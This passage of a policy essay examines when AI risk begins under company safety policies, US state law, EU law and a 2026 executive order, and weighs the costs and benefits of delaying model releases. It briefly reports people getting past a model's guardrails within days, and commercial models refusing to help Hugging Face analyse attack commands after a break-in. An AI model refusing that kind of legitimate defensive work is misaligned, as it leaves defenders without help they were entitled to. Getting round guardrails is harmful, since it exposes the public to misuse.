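The critic also asked Claude Opus 4.6, which read the rule more strictly. It argued that "above and beyond" means the rule concerns the increase in risk, so even a very low risk could qualify if it had risen enough. Anthropic had also written that the model's capabilities could "significantly affect" its previous risk assessment. The critic was less convinced, because a company can analyse a possible increase at length and still conclude that it is small. The wording seems to allow both readings.

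The more serious problem is that the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic's determination. If the company makes it *d* days after staff get the model, the discussion is due on day *d* + 30. According to Claude's analysis, Anthropic conceded that when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. This makes a late determination more plausible, which helps the company's case that it complied. Under such a policy, a company that understands its model less well also gets more time before the discussion is due.

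The critic suggests requiring the determination before internal deployment, much as METR wants testing before internal use. A fixed limit, such as seven days after deployment, would be weaker but would at least make *d* known. The critic doubts that these details matter much for the risk of human extinction and cares about them mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

### What later versions changed

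Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, five days before the announcement. Anthropic (2026) describes the changes in version 3.1 as minor, and says it revised the rules on single-model updates in version 3.3, on May 26.

Version 3.4 settles part of the argument about "significant". An internal model now qualifies if it could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of models Anthropic has already analysed, so a large increase can be enough even if the risk is still low. The comparison used to be with public models. Now, once Anthropic has published an analysis of one unreleased model, a second starts the 30 days only if it is significantly riskier than the first. A series of small increases in risk could therefore pass without a separate analysis, although each regular risk report must still give an overall assessment.

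Version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination. If a company has deployed a significantly riskier model internally since its last risk report, the next report must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. This is a useful check on a company that acted too quickly, but it may come months after staff started using the model.

### Internal use in state and European law

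The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes internal deployment as a simpler starting point in its guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It recommends that developers write a risk report, with an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. Developers still have to judge what counts as "substantially" more capable, but they can't gain time by putting off that judgement.

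The institute designed the guide to satisfy three sets of rules: SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI; the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety; and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The institute says all three require leading developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them.

Under SB 53, different duties start from different events. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition is clearer than Anthropic's "publicly deploy", and it would normally cover partner access. Whether it covers Mythos Preview is still arguable, because a company could describe a limited research programme as evaluation.

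SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Their safety frameworks must also explain how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". The word "extensively" makes this second requirement partly a usage threshold, like Anthropic's threshold for misalignment. On a three-month schedule, a company could use a model like Mythos Preview internally for six weeks and announce it before the next summary was due.

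New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Deadlines for incident reports start much later than the other duties, because an incident has to happen and the company has to find out about it. The reports are useful for learning from failures, but a state that relied on them alone would in effect be treating the risk as starting only when harm is observed.

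Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply from "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The act generally doesn't cover research and development before that point. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also addresses internal use.

The act sets an earlier starting point for the largest models. Koessler and colleagues explain that it classifies a model as posing systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, which can be before the model exists. Koessler and colleagues think compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter because compute is a very imperfect guide to risk. Some models trained with a lot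 of compute may be harmless, and a smaller model may still have a dangerous capability.

### Models already on the market

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If a company had released identical models on August 1 and August 3, 2025, the duties would have applied to the second immediately but to the first only after two years, although both were equally dangerous and available.

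The delay has a practical justification, since a company may struggle to reconstruct records of how it trained an old model. The delay does not imply that older models are safer. If someone finds in 2026 that a debugger brings out an old model's hidden ability to write exploits, that model could be more dangerous than many that came after the deadline.

California's rule has a similar gap, because developers must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. A new tool can make an old model more dangerous without modifying it, so no new report is required. Anthropic's regular risk reports do better, since they cover every model the company still deploys publicly, whatever its release date. People could at least learn from them that the risk has risen.

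### Government access before release

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the date a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before that date. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

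Earlier agreements used a later date than the 2026 order does. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after public release. The 2026 order counts back from release to partners, which for Mythos Preview came weeks before the announcement. But Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". A company might not count a handful of outside testers, for example, and the 30 days would then end later.

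If Mythos Preview's first partners got the model on March 17, three weeks before April 7, a full 30 days of earlier government access would have had to start on February 15, nine days before Anthropic's own staff got it. Anthropic would have had to give the government the model before using it internally, make the partners wait, or agree on a shorter period, which the order allows.

This is early enough to help prepare for attacks by outsiders, but the order does little about risks inside the company. A developer can use a model internally for as long as it likes before planning a release, and if it never plans one, the 30 days never begin. The test for inclusion also considers only hacking ability, so a model with a dangerous ability in biology but modest hacking skills would be outside the arrangement.

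### Starting events compared

| Rule | Starting event | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds | A model has the capability | How many people have access and how likely they are to misuse it |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | People rely heavily on a capable system with access to sensitive assets | Harm from a capable model before people rely on it |
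| Anthropic's automated research threshold | Models could replace its researchers, or it observes or expects a doubling of progress | Large AI contributions that only offset a slowdown |
| Anthropic's analysis of a released model | Public deployment, which the policy doesn't define | Internal use and possibly partner access |
| Anthropic's analysis of an internal model | Its own determination, followed by 30 days | Any time before the determination, and chemical and biological risks |
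| OpenAI's "High" level (April 2025) | Planned deployment | Risk during development |
| Google DeepMind's safety reviews (September 2025) | Planned external launch, or large-scale internal deployment for some models | Small-scale internal use |
| SB 53 transparency report | Deployment to a third party | Internal use, which has separate summaries, and unmodified older models |
| SB 53 and RAISE incident reports | The company learns of an incident | Risk before an incident, and incidents nobody detects |
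| EU AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models | Placing on the EU market | Most earlier internal use and, until August 2027, models on the market before August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before planned release to trusted partners | Models with no planned release, dangers other than hacking, and companies that don't take part |

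## What the answer means for the timing of a release

If risk starts when criminals first get access, a company's safeguards have to work on the day of release, and each month of delay avoids a month of exposure. If risk starts with practical use, the company can release the model, monitor how people use it and respond to misuse.

The second plan works only if the company can see misuse and can undo the release. In the example, the company hosts the exploit-writing model, so it can read requests and close accounts. If it published the weights, it could do neither, and it would need good defences beforehand even if it counted the risk from first use. Good defences would also be needed beforehand for a pandemic virus, because the first misuse may be the catastrophe. The two views therefore lead to clearly different advice only for hosted models whose misuse is visible and does limited damage.

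### When a delay reduces harm

Suppose the company can release the model in March or wait until September. The figures are invented and depend on four assumptions:

- Criminals attack as soon as they get access.
- Hospitals lose $10 million a month if they have repaired nothing, and the loss falls in proportion to the share of systems they have repaired.
- Attacks last 12 months from the day criminals get access, because it takes hospitals that long to replace the vulnerable software once attacks begin.
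- Repairs would cover half the systems in six months at a steady pace, but they stop when attacks begin, because the same staff have to restore damaged systems.

| Decision | Criminals have access | Systems repaired first | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in March | From March | None | $120 million |
| Wait until September without repairs | From September | None | $120 million |
| Wait until September with repairs | From September | Half | $60 million |
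| Wait with repairs, but a rival releases an equal model in May | From May | One-sixth | $100 million |
| Release in March and cut the criminals off after three months | March to May | None | $30 million |

Waiting without repairs delays the loss by six months but prevents none of it. If the company makes repairs while it waits, it saves $60 million. The rival's release reduces that saving to $20 million, and after May the company no longer protects anyone by holding back.

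Releasing and responding works best here, provided the company cuts the criminals off within six months and they can't get the capability elsewhere. But Anthropic took about a year to find out that its biological filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms. A company that took a year to notice the criminals in this example would prevent none of the $120 million in harm.

The effect of a delay without repairs depends mostly on what ends the attacks. A delay removes exposure if the danger will end on a fixed date regardless, but just postpones it if the danger ends only after victims have suffered enough to act. If the hospitals were going to replace the software by the end of the following February anyway, attacks that began in September would last six months and cost $60 million, half the loss without the delay. Similarly, if better screening of DNA orders were going to remove the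 danger of the invented epidemic in two years, each month of delay before then would prevent about 1,000 expected deaths.

The assumption that losses fall in proportion to repairs is optimistic. If the gangs can manage only ten break-ins a month and hundreds of hospitals are vulnerable, they can skip the repaired ones and attack the rest. In the rate formula, repairing half the hospitals halves the chance of success per attempt, but the number of attempts doubles, so the repairs prevent almost no losses until vulnerable hospitals become scarce.

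The assumption that criminals attack at once is pessimistic. In the original example, they needed until October to attack, so hospitals would have had seven months to make repairs after a March release. The hospitals could have used that time only if someone had told them in March what to repair.

### Whom a delay holds back

The table treats criminals as a single group that gets access on one day. In practice, withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something equally good elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues this using a mathematical model of release decisions.

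In Commey's model, a laboratory has already trained an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, for instance through a hosted service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by open weights
- open weights at once, with safeguards
- open weights at once, with few restrictions

Three groups respond to a release. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, while opportunistic attackers mostly depend on easy public access. The third group is the large, scattered population of defenders, such as the people who maintain open-source software.

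While the laboratory restricts its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Releasing the model at once therefore adds

*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to the capability the group can expect to have at that time, where *q* is how useful the model is to it. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more for the defenders.

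The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full *q* in either case because they rarely find substitutes, so delaying the release delays their gain.

Giving defenders early access helps only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders' rate of putting protection in place is *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

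*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline *μ* of 2.5, or about five months on average, a six-month window has a 60% chance of working and a two-month window 32%. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast attackers (*λ* = 4), a one-year window has an 11% chance, and making it longer barely helps.

Commey ranks the four policies by the benefits of access minus the harm from misuse and the losses from weights nobody can withdraw. With the baseline inputs, early access for defenders scores slightly higher than open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%.

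Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the trade-offs and didn't estimate them from data, so these percentages aren't probabilities. The share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32% with narrower or wider ranges of inputs. The paper is therefore poor evidence for any one policy, but it is more useful as a list of what a company would have to find out before claiming that a delay gains time.

Commey's model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which Commey acknowledges as a limitation. The limitation is serious because GLM-5.3 gave everybody a substitute on the same day. The outcome then depends on who puts GLM-5.3 to use first. When Commey allowed for a delay between getting the weights and using them well, immediate release with safeguards did better than early access for defenders only if defenders were quicker than sophisticated attackers.

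Commey's main practical advice is to tie a defender-first release to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source components and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise install repairs. The company should also reconsider its decision if someone publishes comparable weights abroad, running a model becomes much cheaper, people strip out the safeguards or promised repairs don't arrive. In the example, the company would release the model when half the hospitals had installed the repair, whether in July or December, and would review that plan when the rival released its model in May. A milestone is better than a date picked in advance, but the company also needs a final date, because otherwise it would withhold the model indefinitely if the hospitals never reached the milestone.

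### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the partner programme for Mythos Preview, is the best real example of a defender-first release. Its first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified. He noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and he expected such abilities to spread before long.

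Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about.

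In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that people had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISLE's test partly supports that last claim, but the support doesn't extend to writing exploits, where the gap between Mythos Preview and other models was large.

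Anthropic had reasonable answers to some of this. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers. But these reasons don't explain why Anthropic gave no total for repairs by its partners, which would have been a much better measure of the programme's success than the number of flaws they found.

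The programme also left out most defenders. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. The partners protect far more people than that, because many of them make software that others depend on, and Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital outside the programme benefits only if its supplier writes a patch and the hospital installs it.

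The head start was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, nine weeks after announcing the programme. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Tech Outlook, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on April 7 would still have had about four weeks left on that date of the usual 90 days to fix it. The organisations that joined on June 2 had at most a week's lead. Anthropic was relying on Fable 5's guardrails to protect everyone who hadn't finished fixing their software, and people got past the guardrails within days.

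A comparable model whose developer can't control its use also arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. This fits AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months.

Nobody has reported attacks with exploits of this quality, but that may be because criminals have not yet learned to use GLM-5.3, rather than because of Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's test also shows why the number of repairs is a poor measure of safety, since an attacker needs only one way in. Mozilla had fixed those 271 flaws months earlier, which may have made attacks harder, but GLM-5.3 still broke into Firefox with the help of a flaw that nobody had found.

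### Waiting before internal use

The advice to release, watch and respond assumes that some time passes between availability and use. Inside an AI company, there may be no such gap. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, and a new model can start helping to build its successor as soon as it exists. When first availability and first use fall on almost the same day, both views support having safeguards ready before that day.

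On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei thinks AI can't yet build its successors without human help but may be able to soon, and a wait would keep each model from starting on the next one immediately. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

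In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't defend his claim that companies can build AI safely, and considers Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

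A wait may slow progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two". The estimated delays come from a single forecasting model, but the reason behind them seems sound.

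As with the hospitals, how people use the time matters as much as how much of it they get. The Straits Times reports that the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That seems closer to the table's row with repairs than to the one without, although we can't tell from the count how many of the issues were serious.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The 14-day rule also exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and Anthropic decides which work counts. Much research could plausibly be classed either way. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the next model both safer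 and more capable.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, proposes a rule that deals with part of this problem. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor would know when the wait began, and the company couldn't gain time by putting off a judgement about risk, as it can under Anthropic's policy on internal models. The rule is also broader than Amodei's because it covers all internal work except testing. The company could keep training the same model during the wait, because banning this would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

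Neither wait would necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because both proposals allow tests. Commey recounts that OpenAI linked the break-in to internal tests of hacking ability that it ran with reduced safeguards. A company that waits 90 days before using a model still needs to run it for testing during that time, and needs strong security while it does.

Amodei's proposal also met political opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. In September, before Amodei proposed the wait, the presidential adviser David Sacks had answered his first call for a slowdown with "go ahead". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Townhall, 2026) quotes Sacks as arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without a law, and that asking for one looks like an attempt to shape regulation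 in their own favour. This is a fair challenge to a company that believes its own unreleased model is dangerous, but it is less convincing as a general policy because a voluntary wait doesn't bind rivals, and a rival's release in May undid most of the delay in the example.

### What waiting costs

A delay also withholds the model from people who would use it well. Suppose ordinary users of the exploit-writing model, such as programmers checking their own code, would gain $8 million a month from it, and a better model will replace it on the same date whether or not the company waits. A six-month delay then costs them $48 million. With repairs, the delay saves hospitals $60 million, for a net gain of $12 million. Without repairs, it saves hospitals nothing, for a net loss of $48 million. If the rival releases its model in May, users can switch to it, so they lose only $16 million while hospitals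 save $20 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If users would gain $10 million a month or more, even the six-month delay with repairs is not worthwhile.

Some of the lost benefit is security. According to Anthropic, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company released a code-scanning tool to them. That is many times the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched in open-source projects. The comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview, because the businesses were repairing their own code and the 2,100 may include minor flaws. It is still decent evidence that more flaws can get fixed if many defenders have a good model than if only a few have an excellent one.

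Restricted access can also fail defenders in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it first tried leading commercial models, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the material looked like an attack. Commey says the company finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A tested arrangement for emergency access might have solved this problem without anyone publishing weights, but Hugging Face didn't have one.

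Developers don't bear all these losses, and some may profit from restriction. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and keeps customers dependent on it, whether or not it improves security. A company may therefore restrict a model for longer than is best for society. Delay can also hurt the developer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Companies have financial reasons both to wait too long and to release too early, so it is hard to tell from a release date how dangerous the company thinks the model is.

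Waiting also means learning less about how people will use a model. For example, the weakness in Fable 5's guardrails became known only after the public release. More months of private testing might have revealed it, but the Glasswing partners had agreed to use the model for security work and had little reason to try to get around filters meant for other people.
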